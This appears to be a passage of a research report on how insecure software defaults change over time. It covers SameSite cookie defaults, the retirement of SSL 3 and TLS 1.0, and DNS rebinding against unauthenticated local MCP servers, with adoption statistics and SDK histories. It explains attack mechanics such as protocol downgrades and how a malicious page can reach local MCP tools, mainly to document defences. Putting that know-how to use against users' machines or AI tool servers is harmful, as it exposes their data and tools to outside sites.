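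Mozilla's *Firefox rolls out Total Cookie Protection by default to more users worldwide* (2022) announced in June 2022 that the feature was becoming a default. MacRumors' *Firefox's Total Cookie Protection Now Available to All Users by Default* (2022) says it is meant to stop trackers from using cookies to follow people between websites. It keeps a separate set of cookies for each site the user visits. This also blocks forged requests from content embedded in a malicious page, because the bank's usual cookie isn't in that page's set. But it doesn't stop the forged bank transfer if the form takes the whole browser window to the bank, since the bank is then the site the user is visiting. Against that attack, even a Lax default with a two-minute gap protects users better than a default of None.

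A Mozilla engineer later wrote in the same bug tracker that Mozilla would probably try again eventually, but had no plans to in 2025. A user answering in the Mozilla support forum thread *SameSite flag no longer default?* said the default was still off in Firefox 149. The person who asked had found announcements of the change but none of its reversal, and said most of their colleagues thought Firefox still had the safer default.

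Apple's attempt was much shorter. In the discussion under Wolfe (2024), *Update remaining tests to conform to new SameSite=Lax by default cookie behavior*, Apple engineer Charlie Wolfe confirmed in September 2024 that the Lax default in test versions of iOS 18 was intentional. The bug report Chon (2024), *iOS 18 does not allow a client application to specify SameSite=None*, describes a company app that stored a login cookie on the user's phone. Apple's programming interface let apps label cookies Lax or Strict but had no option for None, so the app had relied on leaving the label out. When Apple changed the default, the app's developers had no way to keep the old behaviour. Other companies reported similar failures after the release. On 3 October Wolfe wrote that iOS 18.0.1 had restored None as the default.

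Chrome gave sites a way to opt out months before it made SameSite=Lax the default, and it delayed the change partly because the opt-out failed in Safari. web.dev's developer guide *SameSite cookies explained* lists the Lax default as unsupported in Safari and switched off in Firefox.

The formal standard has had little influence on either company. A December 2020 draft had a default equivalent to Lax, according to a message on a mailing list of the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. The standard, *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), was still a draft in November 2026, and one of its three editors works for Apple.

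### Adoption by 2026

Browsers differ in how they treat cookies with no SameSite label, so the effect of the default can be measured on the same cookies. HTTP Archive's *Cookies*, part of a yearly survey of the web, covers the million most popular sites in July 2025. On their desktop versions, 66% of first-party cookies had no SameSite label, 19% had Lax, 3% had Strict and 11% had None. Chrome, which treats unlabelled cookies as Lax, therefore gave at least some SameSite protection to 88% of these cookies, compared with 22% in a browser that treats unlabelled ones as None. Differences between sites or their owners can't explain the gap, because the cookies are identical. The gap overstates the gain in security, though, because many of the cookies only measure traffic and would be useless to an attacker.

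Site owners have continued to add SameSite labels slowly. For *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, Helme (2026) requested the home pages of a million popular sites on 13 June 2026, and 819,002 responded. Of these, 314,878 set at least one cookie, and 176,300 of those (56%) used a SameSite label.

Khodayari and Pellegrino's 18.94% from 2021 is a share of all sites, including those that set no cookies. Helme's 56% covers only sites that set cookies, and as a share of all sites his figure is 21.5%. The studies also used different lists and methods, and Helme covered less popular sites, which may label their cookies less often. But the small difference suggests that owners who hadn't labelled their cookies by the enforcement dates felt little pressure to do so afterwards. Nearly 139,000 of the sites that set cookies in 2026 depended entirely on the visitor's browser for protection. The 56% also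 includes some sites that used the label to turn protection off, because the crawl didn't separate the three values.

### Chrome's reversal on third-party cookies

Google also planned a larger change to cookies but abandoned it. Advertisers use third-party cookies to recognise the same person across sites. In January 2020, a month before the SameSite switch, Google announced that Chrome would stop supporting these cookies within two years. Firefox and Safari were already restricting them.

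The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating Google's plan to remove third-party cookies in January 2021. Google makes the browser but also sells advertising, and it can learn about people through its own services, so the CMA was concerned that rivals who depended on the cookies would lose more than Google did. In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google not to remove the cookies until the CMA's competition concerns had been resolved.

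Google postponed the removal of third-party cookies from Chrome several times. In July 2024 it proposed to let users choose instead, and in April 2025 it dropped the plan for a separate prompt. They therefore stay on unless the user disables them in Chrome's settings. The CMA released Google from its commitments in October 2025.

It's hard to know how much of this was due to the CMA. The regulator never prohibited the change outright, and advertisers and publishers had their own objections. HTTP Archive also reports that by the end of 2025 Google was phasing out most of the Privacy Sandbox technologies it had promised as replacements. But the commitments did at least stop Google from setting the date alone, as it had with SameSite. Regulation helped keep an old default in place here because the company that could change it also competed with the businesses that relied on it.

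Advertising companies could also comply with the SameSite default more easily than with the removal of third-party cookies. Under the default, they only had to add the None label to their cookies, and nearly 100% of third-party cookies had that label in July 2025. If browsers had removed third-party cookies, these companies would have had no way to opt out and no equivalent to move to, whereas websites affected by the removal of old TLS versions could upgrade to a newer one.

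## Old versions of TLS

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. It encrypts traffic between a client, such as a browser, and a server, and lets the client check that it has reached the right server. Its predecessor was SSL. According to *Coming of Age* (Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues, 2018), SSL 3 came out in November 1996, TLS 1.0 in January 1999, TLS 1.1 in April 2006, TLS 1.2 in August 2008 and TLS 1.3 in August 2018.

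The insecure default here is that most software kept accepting old versions of TLS after newer ones had fixed their weaknesses. Google could change how cookies were treated by changing only its own browser, but a TLS connection needs a version that both sides support, so browsers and servers can delay each other in dropping old versions.

### Support and use

The client opens a connection by telling the server which versions and ciphers (encryption methods) it can use, and the server chooses from these. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) explains that the two normally settle on the newest version they have in common. A server can therefore support TLS 1.0 for years without ever using it with an up-to-date browser.

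Surveys of old TLS versions measure three things. Some measure support by counting the servers that would still accept an old version. Others connect with modern software and record the version each server picks, so an old version appears only where the server has nothing newer. A third kind measures use by counting real connections, so its results depend on the clients as well as the servers.

The share of sites that support TLS 1.0 can be more than a hundred times the share of connections that use it. DigiCert's *Deprecating TLS 1.0 & 1.1* (March 2018) reported that 88% of the sites in SSL Pulse, SSL Labs' monthly test of 150,000 popular sites, supported TLS 1.0. At about the same time, 11% of the traffic on Cloudflare, which relays traffic for other companies' websites, used TLS 1.0. That October, Benjamin's *Modernizing Transport Security* (2018) put TLS 1.0 and 1.1 together at 0.5% of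 Chrome's encrypted connections. Apple's figure for Safari was below 0.36%, according to The SSL Store's *Apple, Microsoft, Google Announce Plans to Disable TLS 1.0, TLS 1.1*. Cloudflare's traffic comes from all kinds of programs, many of them older than a typical browser, which probably explains much of the gap between its figure and Chrome's.

Use of an old version can also be higher than a scan of servers suggests. *TLS in the wild* (Holz, Amann and colleagues, 2015) reports that 39.26% of the email and chat servers scanned across the internet that summer chose TLS 1.0. It also reports that 58.79% of connections used TLS 1.0 in nine days of email and chat traffic leaving the University of California at Berkeley. The scanning software supported TLS 1.2, so TLS 1.0 appeared only when the server was out of date, but in real traffic an old email program could also be the cause.

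### The slow start of TLS 1.2

TLS 1.2 existed for years before most people could use it. OpenSSL, an encryption library that many servers rely on, added it in March 2012. Chrome and Internet Explorer followed in the second half of 2013 and Firefox in February 2014. Netcraft's *Browsers on track to block 850,000 TLS 1.0 sites* attributes the delay to a widespread belief that TLS 1.0 was good enough.

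Kotzias and colleagues analysed 319 billion connections from universities and research networks, mostly in North America. In 2012, about 90% of connections used TLS 1.0. In *The Era of TLS 1.3*, Holz, Amann and colleagues (2019) drew on the same monitoring project and found that TLS 1.2 didn't account for more than half of connections until mid-2014, almost six years after its release. By February 2018, TLS 1.0's share had fallen to 2.8%.

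If TLS 1.0 still had about half of connections in mid-2014, its hazard rate from then on was about 0.8 a year, a half-life of roughly ten months. Browser makers hadn't yet set a deadline for dropping it. When a browser or server added support for TLS 1.2, version negotiation switched its connections to TLS 1.2 wherever the other side already supported it.

### Heartbleed and POODLE

Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was a bug in OpenSSL that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, including its private keys. A patch fixed it. Kotzias and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 5.9% of servers vulnerable in its first scan and fewer than 2% within a month, so the vulnerable share had a half-life of less than three weeks. They found 0.32% still vulnerable in May 2018, which means that over the next four years the hazard rate was at most 0.46 a year, a half-life of at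 least a year and a half. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Bulletin on Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2015) cites a report of more than 200,000 vulnerable devices 18 months after the announcement.

POODLE was a flaw in the design of SSL 3, so the real fix was to switch that version off. Google's *This POODLE bites* (2014) announced the flaw on 14 October, when SSL 3 was nearly 18 years old and almost all browsers still supported it. Some servers had bugs that made connections using newer versions fail, so browsers retried with an older version. An attacker on the network could cause these failures, force the connection down to SSL 3 and then decrypt parts of it. Supporting TLS 1.2 did not prevent this if both sides also accepted SSL 3.

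Chrome stopped falling back to SSL 3 on 18 November 2014, five weeks after the announcement. Opera and Firefox did the same by the end of March 2015, and the IETF withdrew SSL 3 that June in *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (Barnes, Thomson and colleagues, 2015). Servers took much longer to drop it. More than 45% still supported SSL 3 in September 2015, and just under 25% did in May 2018. Between those dates, servers dropped SSL 3 at a hazard rate of about 0.22 a year, which corresponds to a half-life of just over three years.

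It is hard to tell how much POODLE itself contributed. Kotzias and colleagues point out that SSL 3 traffic had already dwindled before the announcement. A chart in F5 Labs' *2017 TLS Telemetry Report* shows support for SSL 3 dropping sharply afterwards. These findings are compatible because the first is about use and the second is about support. The server scans that Kotzias and colleagues used began in August 2015, ten months after the announcement, so they would have missed an early drop in support.

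A server patched for Heartbleed still worked with all the same clients, but turning off SSL 3 cut off any client that supported nothing newer, and the operator might not know which customers or machines those were. Operators also had less reason to hurry once browsers had dropped the fallback to SSL 3, because browser users were then safe from POODLE whatever the server did.

Patching speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast defaults change. Heartbleed's first month is closer to an upper limit on that speed, because the flaw was frightening and the fix was harmless. Operators who had not patched by then, despite the publicity, were slow to do so later. After that month the two cases look more alike, with a hazard rate of up to 0.46 for Heartbleed against 0.22 for SSL 3.

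### Attacks on individual ciphers

The other attacks that Kotzias and colleagues studied support the idea that the difficulty of the fix matters more than the publicity. In March 2013 researchers published the first of several increasingly practical attacks on RC4, a cipher that could not be made safe by patching only the client or only the server. RC4's share of connections fell from 60% in August 2013 to almost zero in March 2018. Servers moved away from RC4 first, and the number of clients offering it began to fall about 18 months later, when browser makers removed it.

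Here too, many sites still supported RC4 after almost none depended on it. In SSL Pulse, the share of sites that accepted RC4 fell from 92.8% in October 2013 to 19.1% in 2018. Over the same period, the number of sites that accepted nothing else fell from 4,248 to one. When browsers dropped RC4, those sites had to change or lose their visitors, while sites that also accepted other ciphers kept working without any change.

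Two earlier attacks, BEAST and Lucky 13, had no clear effect on traffic. Both targeted CBC, the main alternative to RC4 at the time. They were difficult to carry out, software makers could patch around them, and the better ciphers in TLS 1.2 weren't yet widely available. After BEAST, experts even advised server operators to switch from CBC to RC4, two years before the attacks on RC4.

A much larger change followed Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures about government surveillance. More servers began choosing ciphers with forward secrecy, which stops someone who records traffic now from decrypting it later with a stolen server key. The share of connections with this protection rose from less than 40% in 2012 to more than 90% in 2018. Kotzias and colleagues caution that the timing doesn't prove the disclosures were the cause. The change was easy to make because over 80% of clients already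 supported forward secrecy in 2012, servers didn't need new certificates, and the modern form was usually faster.

Old options can also become dangerous long after anyone needs them. In the 1990s, US export law required deliberately weak ciphers in software sold abroad. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, yet in 2012 clients still offered these ciphers in 28% of connections. In 2015 researchers found two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that could force connections to use them. By 2018 clients offered them in only 1% of connections.

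### The payment card deadline

Five card companies, including Visa and MasterCard, founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to set security rules for businesses that handle card payments. These rules aren't law, but a business has to follow them to take cards, so they work much like a vendor mandate.

In April 2015 the PCI Security Standards Council gave businesses until 30 June 2016 to stop relying on SSL and TLS 1.0 for security. That December it extended the deadline to 30 June 2018. In the announcement (PCI Security Standards Council, 2015), general manager Stephen Orfei said the migration was technically simple but "a lot of business issues surfaced". The council wanted to protect merchants without turning away their customers. Some payment companies served thousands of international clients, each with its own TLS settings.

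*Date Change for Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (Gray, 2015) sets out the revised rule, which treated new and existing systems differently. New systems had to use TLS 1.1 or later immediately. Payment processors had to offer it by June 2016, and everyone else had to finish switching by June 2018. Until then, a business whose security scan found SSL could submit a migration plan instead of fixing the problem. Payment terminals could keep the old versions even after the deadline if someone had verified that the known attacks didn't work on them.

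DigiCert credited the approaching deadline with finally getting companies to act. GitHub switched off TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in February 2018, which broke several developer tools. The content networks KeyCDN and Fastly set dates in March and May, and Cloudflare chose 4 June for its API. Many companies dropped TLS 1.1 along with 1.0, although the rule still allowed 1.1.

Even so, 88% of the sites in SSL Pulse still supported TLS 1.0 in March 2018, almost three years after the council's first announcement and three months before the final deadline. Many popular sites don't handle card payments, and some that do may have waited until the last few weeks. The deadline clearly prompted large service companies to act, but its effect on the whole web was still small that March.

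### The browser makers' joint removal

In October 2018, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that their browsers would stop accepting TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020. Benjamin's reasons for Chrome's change included broken cryptography, the payment card rule and the IETF's plan to deprecate both versions.

Chrome first showed warnings only to developers, then labelled affected sites "Not Secure", and planned a full-page warning for Chrome 81 in early 2020. *Intent to Remove* (Thompson, 2020) reported that old versions accounted for 0.68% of page loads in January 2019 and 0.3% a year later. This decline corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.82 per year, about the same as for university connections between 2014 and 2018. The announcement may not have sped up the decline, or it may have prevented the slowdown that usually occurs late in a migration.

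Mozilla went first. Firefox 74, released on 10 March 2020, blocked sites that had nothing newer than TLS 1.1, according to Mozilla's *It's the Boot for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (2020). A button on the error page let visitors continue, but it turned the old versions back on for every site. By 23 March Mozilla had reversed the change so that people could reach government sites with information about COVID-19, according to its *Firefox Release Notes*. On 3 April, the day Google rolled back its SameSite default, Thompson postponed Chrome's full-page warning until at least version 84, which was due in July.

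An entry in Mozilla's bug tracker then proposed keeping the old versions enabled in Firefox because Google and Microsoft were also delaying. Firefox disabled them in version 78 on 30 June 2020. Chrome's warning still let visitors continue to the site, and companies could turn the warning off with a policy setting until May 2021. In November 2021 Thompson announced that Chrome 98 would refuse connections using the old versions outright from February 2022, more than three years after the original announcement.

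Browser makers are reluctant to block a site that still opens in a rival's browser, because users may switch. Dropping old versions of TLS together removed that worry. Chromium's reviewers approved the removal within four days of the request, and one cited the value of acting "in lockstep with other vendors". Google had no such agreement for the SameSite default, which Firefox and Safari still don't have.

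The formal standard came last, in March 2021, when the IETF published *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (RFC 8996), although it had recommended TLS 1.2 since 2008. Böck (2021) wrote in *IETF formally deprecates TLS 1.0 and 1.1* that the RFC merely codified what was already common practice.

### Servers after the removal

The browser makers' deadline put real pressure only on sites that supported no newer version of TLS. Netcraft counted 850,000 sites that browsers were about to block. In May 2019, Holz and colleagues connected to encrypted sites from a list of the million most popular, and about 2.2% of them chose TLS 1.0 when offered TLS 1.3.

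Such sites have now almost disappeared from the popular web. In the second part of the June 2026 analysis by Helme (2026), 89% of the nearly 647,000 sites with a recorded version chose TLS 1.3, and almost all the others chose TLS 1.2. Only 106 chose TLS 1.0, down from 512 in June 2022.

Support for the old versions lasted much longer. *Old TLS versions* (Kopriva, 2021) used data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and reported that 50.15% of web servers still accepted TLS 1.0 in March 2021. That was almost the same share as six months earlier, even though the main browsers had already deprecated it. *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024* (Kopriva, 2024) reported a share of about 22% in December 2024, which had barely changed that year.

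Applying the hazard formula to each measure gives:

| Measure | Period | Share | Hazard rate per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University connections using TLS 1.0 | Mid-2014 to February 2018 | About 50% to 2.8% | 0.8 | 10 months |
| Chrome page loads using TLS 1.0 or 1.1 | January 2019 to January 2020 | 0.68% to 0.3% | 0.82 | 10 months |
| Popular sites choosing TLS 1.0 | May 2019 to June 2022 | 2.2% to 0.09% | 1.0 | 8 months |
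| Popular sites choosing TLS 1.0 | June 2022 to June 2026 | 0.09% to 0.016% | 0.43 | 19 months |
| Servers accepting SSL 3 | September 2015 to May 2018 | 45% to 25% | 0.22 | 3.2 years |
| Servers accepting TLS 1.0 | March 2021 to December 2024 | 50% to 22% | 0.22 | 3.2 years |

Use of the old versions and dependence on them halved in less than a year for most of the period, while support took about three years to halve. The decline among popular sites was fastest in the interval that includes the browser makers' deadline, as expected if the deadline worked. That comparison is rough because the 2019 scan used a different list of sites from the later two scans, and Helme rebuilt much of the TLS measurement for 2026.

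The half-life of TLS 1.0 support may be even longer than three years. Kopriva's percentages cover all public addresses that respond on the usual port for encrypted web traffic, including home routers. In late 2024, only about 44% of these addresses supported TLS 1.2, which nearly every working TLS server supports, so presumably many of the others offered no usable TLS. Among the addresses that did, the share accepting TLS 1.0 could have been close to half. If a smaller share of addresses lacked usable TLS in the 2021 data, TLS 1.0 support among working servers fell less than the two percentages suggest.

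Most of the servers that still accept TLS 1.0 probably don't need it. DigiCert suspected that operators left it on "just in case" or forgot about it when they added newer versions. But some servers still have old clients. Kotzias and colleagues reported that millions of phones in 2018 still ran a version of Android that supported nothing newer. Makers of printers and other connected devices often don't provide updates. A commenter on Kopriva's 2021 post described a postal meter that stopped working after a firewall update interfered with its TLS 1.0 connection.

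Kopriva didn't consider the remaining support much of a problem, because browsers no longer use the old versions unless configured to. That is reasonable for people browsing the web, but their safety depends on the browser, and other programs may still accept a downgrade.

### TLS 1.3 and the hosting companies

TLS 1.3 spread much faster than TLS 1.2 had. Holz and colleagues found almost no use of TLS 1.2 in early 2012, more than three years after its release. In April 2019, eight months after the final TLS 1.3 standard came out, 4.6% of connections used TLS 1.3, and clients offered it in 39.8%. In May 2019, 21.7% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular used it.

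A few companies made most of that change. Cloudflare handled 13.5% of the encrypted sites on the list but 59.8% of those with TLS 1.3. It had offered draft versions to its customers since September 2016. Popularity made almost no difference, since 21.9% of the top thousand sites had TLS 1.3, practically the same share as for the whole list. If individual owners had made the decision, the largest sites, with their own security teams, would probably have been ahead.

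The pattern was even clearer among ordinary .com, .net and .org sites. The website builder Squarespace hosted 3.6% of the roughly 65 million encrypted domains and 29.8% of the 7.8 million with TLS 1.3. Both shares equal about 2.3 million domains, so practically every Squarespace site must have had the new version. GoDaddy hosted 15.2% of the encrypted domains, or nearly ten million, and almost none of them had TLS 1.3. At both companies, millions of site owners got the TLS version their host had chosen.

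Hosting also explains some differences between country domains. TLS 1.3 reached 80% of encrypted sites under the Central African Republic's domain and 75% under Tokelau's, compared with 3.8% under Germany's and 2.8% under Japan's. Anyone can register names under the first two domains for free, and Cloudflare hosts most of the resulting sites.

Large companies had a further advantage when they controlled both ends of a connection. Facebook could add TLS 1.3 to its apps and servers without waiting for anyone else, and by August 2018 it reported that more than half of its traffic used the new version.

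The designers of TLS 1.3 also worked hard to avoid breaking existing connections. Early trials in Chrome and Firefox failed on networks where security equipment rejected the unfamiliar messages, and the browser makers temporarily withdrew it. The designers then made the opening messages look like those of TLS 1.2 and put the real version number in an extension that older servers ignore. A hosting company could then switch on TLS 1.3 for millions of sites without cutting off old clients. Removing TLS 1.0 can cut off old clients, so the speed of TLS 1.3 adoption shows how quickly central control can spread a compatible addition but is weaker evidence about removals.

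The same thing has since happened with encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. Helme found in June 2026 that 358,115 sites, about 44% of those that responded, used a key exchange method that combines conventional and quantum-resistant techniques. A couple of years earlier, site owners had to make a deliberate effort to enable this method. Helme attributes the change mainly to Cloudflare and Google, which turned the method on by default for sites behind their networks.

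## DNS rebinding, from browsers to MCP software kits

DNS rebinding lets a website reach small web servers running on people's own computers, including many MCP servers. No company controls these servers the way Cloudflare controls the websites behind its network. Either the browser that carries the request or the server that receives it can stop the attack.

### How a website reaches a local program

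A server that listens only on localhost, the address a computer uses for itself, accepts connections only from the same machine, so its developer may see no need for a login. But the browser is on that machine too, and it runs code from the websites the user visits.

The browser's main safeguard is the same-origin policy, which usually lets a page send requests to another origin but not read the replies. An origin is the combination of http or https, a host name and a port number. The policy compares host names, but the browser connects to numerical addresses, which it looks up in DNS, the internet's directory of names. The owner of a name decides what the lookup returns. In DNS rebinding, the owner of a malicious site changes the answer so that the site's name points to the visitor's own machine. The browser still treats this as the same origin, so the page can read replies from a local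 program. If that program is an MCP server with no login, the page can call its tools.

A server can defend against DNS rebinding by checking the Host header. Every request has one, and it contains the name that the browser looked up. During an attack this is the malicious site's name, and code on the page can't change it, so a server that accepts only names such as localhost will refuse the request. The Origin header also reveals the attack because it names the site that made the request, but browsers leave it out of some requests. Requiring a login works too. Browsers store login cookies by host name, so a request to the malicious name arrives without the cookies for localhost, and the page doesn't have the secret token that a real MCP client would send.

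### Partial defences in browsers

Researchers described a form of the attack against Java in 1996 and a more general one in 2001. Browser makers responded with pinning, where the browser keeps using the first address it finds for a name, at least for a while.

By 2007 pinning no longer worked. Jackson, Barth and colleagues found that nearly 90% of the browsers they measured were vulnerable (*Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks*, 2009, the journal version of a 2007 conference paper). Plug-ins such as Java and Flash were the worst problem, because they looked up addresses separately from the browser and could open raw network connections. The researchers estimated that an attacker who spent less than $100 on advertising could temporarily use 100,000 visitors' internet addresses to send spam or commit click fraud.

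Stricter pinning would have broken ordinary websites. Jackson and colleagues looked up 336 host names that the 100 most visited English-language sites used for embedded content, and 42% of them had more than one address. A browser that stuck to a single address could not have used most of the alternatives if that server failed. Browser makers therefore kept pins short or easy to release. Safari 3 held an address for one second. Internet Explorer 7 held one for 30 minutes, but switched within a second if the server became unavailable.

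The plug-in makers acted fairly quickly. According to the disclosure timeline on Stanford's page for *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (2007), the researchers notified vendors on 28 April 2007. Sun fixed Java about five months later, on 3 October, and Adobe fixed Flash after about seven months, on 3 December.

Those fixes stopped the raw connections but not rebinding through ordinary web requests. Against this, the researchers recommended two defences outside the browser. A network's DNS software can discard any answer that gives an outside name an internal address, and several open-source router projects adopted this filter. Individual servers can check the Host header. Both work, but someone has to set them up on each network or server, and home routers often have no expected name to check the header against. The safe option was available from 2007, but for the next 18 years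 the safety of most local programs depended on whether their developers had heard of it.

### Chrome's permission prompt

Google first planned to close the gap in the browser with Private Network Access. Before passing on a website's request to a local device, Chrome would send the device a preliminary request to opt in. Every printer, router or local program that a website legitimately used would have needed new software to respond. *Intent to Extend Experiment*, a post on Chrome's feature tracker, Chromestatus, explains that Google eventually replaced this plan with Local Network Access. Chrome now prompts the user for permission instead, so the device doesn't need to change.

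Google invited developers to test the prompt in June 2025 (Chrome for Developers, 2025) and turned it on by default in Chrome 142 that October. The prompt appears when a public website tries to connect to a device on the visitor's network or a program on the visitor's machine. Chrome decides whether a connection is local from the IP address the domain name resolves to, so changing the DNS answer doesn't get around the check.

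Chrome also lets only pages loaded over an encrypted connection ask for permission, which makes its protection against rebinding stronger than a prompt alone. Most local servers use plain http, and a malicious page must also use http to share an origin with them, so Chrome should block the request without asking the user. Google has temporarily relaxed this condition for sites that enrol in a trial, which it extended to Chrome 152 to give them more time to move to encrypted pages.

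The prompt also interrupts legitimate uses. On its *Duo Desktop* help page, Northwestern University tells people to click "Allow" so that a login-security program on their computer keeps working. Instructions like this may make users quicker to allow requests from sites they know less well. According to Chromestatus, web developers' reactions were mixed, partly because Private Network Access would not have needed a prompt.

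The first version left some connections unrestricted. Google postponed the check for WebSockets, which keep a two-way connection open, from Chrome 144 to 147 because of holidays and business customers' concerns. Android WebView, the component that apps use to display web pages, grants the permission automatically.

### The other browsers

Microsoft's Edge, which uses Chrome's code, followed one version number later, in Edge 143, according to Esri's *What to know about new permission prompt for Google Chrome 142* (2025). Firefox took longer. Mozilla's tracker entry for the feature, *Bug 1481298*, had been open for seven years when Mozilla planned to start with Firefox 147 users who had chosen strict tracking protection. Mozilla's *Control personal device and local network permissions in Firefox* gives version 149 for that step and 151 for the start of a gradual rollout to everyone. Mozilla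 announced the restriction for all users in the Firefox 150 release notes but removed the announcement within about a day, as LWN (2026) noted.

| Browser | Protection by default |
|---|---|
| Chrome | From version 142, October 2025; WebSockets scheduled for version 147 |
| Edge | From version 143, by December 2025 |
| Firefox on desktop | From version 153, July 2026; WebSockets from version 154, August 2026 |
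| Brave | Its own permission for access to localhost |
| Safari | None announced; Apple's WebKit team had not responded to Google's request for a position |

The Firefox entries come from CyberInsider and Linuxiac's *Firefox 154 Adds WebSocket Local Network Protection and New AI Controls*, and the Brave and Safari entries from Chromestatus.

In June 2025 researchers revealed that tracking scripts from Meta and Yandex were using localhost to follow millions of Android users across the web. The incident may have contributed to Firefox's prompt, which a FOSDEM conference talk, *Cleaning Up Local Mess*, presented as an answer to such tracking. It can't have started Google's project, because Chrome already had a version ready for testing that month.

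### A rule the SDKs didn't enforce

DNS rebinding threatens local MCP servers that use SSE or Streamable HTTP without a login. Local servers that use stdio are safe from it because they have no web address for a page to reach.

MCP's designers knew about DNS rebinding. As Model Context Protocol now publishes it, the first revision of the specification, dated 5 November 2024, requires servers to validate the Origin header on every incoming connection to prevent the attack. It also recommends that local servers listen only on localhost and that all servers use authentication. The November 2025 revision added that a server must refuse a request with an invalid Origin header and return error 403. The July 2026 revision kept both requirements.

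Most developers rely on an SDK to follow the specification for them, and for the first half-year the main SDKs had no check for DNS rebinding. A contributor with the username ddworken then wrote one for several of them. According to NewReleases' *Implementation for Spec revision 2025-06-18*, it arrived in Python SDK 1.10.0, the release for the specification's June 2025 revision. TypeScript SDK 1.13.3 added it at about the same time. Both SDKs left it off by default. The TypeScript documentation that ddworken wrote in *Implement DNS Rebinding Protections per spec* gives backwards compatibility as the reason and urges anyone running a local server to turn the check on.

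To enable the protection, developers had to turn on a setting and list the host names or origins that the server should accept. Without a list, the SDK checked nothing. Once a developer listed allowed origins, the original code refused every request without an Origin header. Programs other than browsers often don't send one, so this could lock out the MCP clients that the server was for. Turning on that version of the check for everyone, with a list of origins, would probably have broken many working servers.

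Still, the next release of the TypeScript SDK, version 1.14.0, broke compatibility in other ways to comply with the specification, according to Model Context Protocol's *Releases*.

*Add support for DNS rebinding protections* (ddworken, 2025) proposed the same optional check for the Java SDK. A project member replied that the specification required validation, so the SDK should enable it by default, even if that meant a breaking change. ddworken saw a good case for that but wanted a separate change, coordinated across all the MCP SDKs.

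Another reviewer objected that the specification named the wrong header, because browsers don't always send Origin, whereas Host directly reveals a rebinding attack. ddworken agreed that checking Host mattered more, but defended checking Origin as a second layer that also helps against cross-site request forgery. The specification still mentions only Origin, although the later fixes rely largely on Host.

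### The default as a vulnerability

On 2 December 2025 the TypeScript and Python SDKs each received an entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities. *CVE-2025-66414*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes the TypeScript SDK's failure to enable DNS rebinding protection by default. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) describes the same failure in the Python SDK. Both entries use CWE-1188, the category for insecure defaults.

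The TypeScript documentation had already described the default for about five months. A CVE entry also reaches developers who don't read the documentation, through tools that compare a project's software packages with lists of vulnerable versions, such as the one GitLab sells. The entries also had high severity scores, 7.6 or 8.1 out of 10 depending on the version of the scoring system. Neither entry mentions a real attack, so there is no sign that an incident forced the change.

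If the Origin rule was in the specification from MCP's release on 25 November 2024, the SDKs took about seven months to offer the protection and another five to turn it on by default, 372 days in all. OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) lists 23 affected versions, including one beta, that the TypeScript maintainers published in those last five months with the option present but off by default.

The new defaults, in TypeScript SDK 1.24.0 and Python SDK 1.23.0, don't cover every server. In Python, protection turns on automatically for localhost servers created with FastMCP, the SDK's simpler interface. Developers who use the lower-level components have to configure it themselves, and Model Context Protocol's *transport_security* documentation shows that this was still true in version 2. A later entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* concerns the Python SDK's WebSocket transport, which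 the maintainers had never connected to the protection.

The TypeScript fix has a similar gap. It works automatically for servers on localhost that use a new helper function, createMcpExpressApp. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025), developers with their own set-up of Express, a popular web framework, must both upgrade and add the Host check to their code. If they only upgrade, their server will pass a scanner that checks version numbers but will remain open to the attack.

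### SDKs in other languages

The coordinated change ddworken wanted didn't happen. The Go SDK kept the insecure default until version 1.4.0, and OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) appeared on 2 April 2026, four months after the first two advisories. On 29 April, DaleSeo (2026) reported in *DNS rebinding vulnerability in rmcp Streamable HTTP server transport* that the Rust SDK had not checked the Host header before its own version 1.4.0. According to Mondoo's *GHSA-8jxr-pr72-r468*, the Java SDK didn't validate the Origin header until version 1.0.0, "in violation of the MCP specification". Some Java servers were safe anyway because their web framework already validated the header.

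In March 2026, chr-hertel (2026), in *[Server] Add DNS rebinding protection feature with middleware*, proposed adding the check to the PHP SDK, and the proposal was still open in April. chr-hertel's stated reason was "conformance requirements", which suggests that formal requirements for SDKs had more effect than the same rule in the specification alone.

| SDK | Optional protection | Protection by default | Time since MCP's release |
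|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | Version 1.13.3, mid-2025 | Version 1.24.0, with the helper on localhost | 12 months |
| Python | Version 1.10.0, mid-2025 | Version 1.23.0, with FastMCP on localhost | 12 months |
| Go | No separate optional stage | Version 1.4.0 | Up to 16 months |
| Rust | No separate optional stage | Version 1.4.0 | Up to 17 months |

The times for Go and Rust run to the advisories, so the fixes themselves may have come somewhat earlier.

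Go's maintainers were slower but changed the default more thoroughly. Their check covers any request that arrives through localhost, and developers get it by upgrading, without editing their code. It also broke at least one legitimate set-up. In the discussion *DNS rebinding protection*, a developer explained that they could no longer reach their server through dev.local.com, a custom name they had given their own machine. The check blocks such requests because a rebinding attack also reaches localhost through an unfamiliar name. The maintainers offered two ways to turn the check off and planned to remove one of them in version 1.6.0.

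Some developers added a protection but left it off by default. *CVE-2026-11624* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, covers an MCP server whose users originally couldn't restrict host names. Its developers added the option in version 0.25.0 but set it to accept every name by default, to avoid breaking existing set-ups. INCIBE rates the original flaw as critical, and users who ignore the warning the server prints at startup are as exposed as before.

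### How quickly old versions fade

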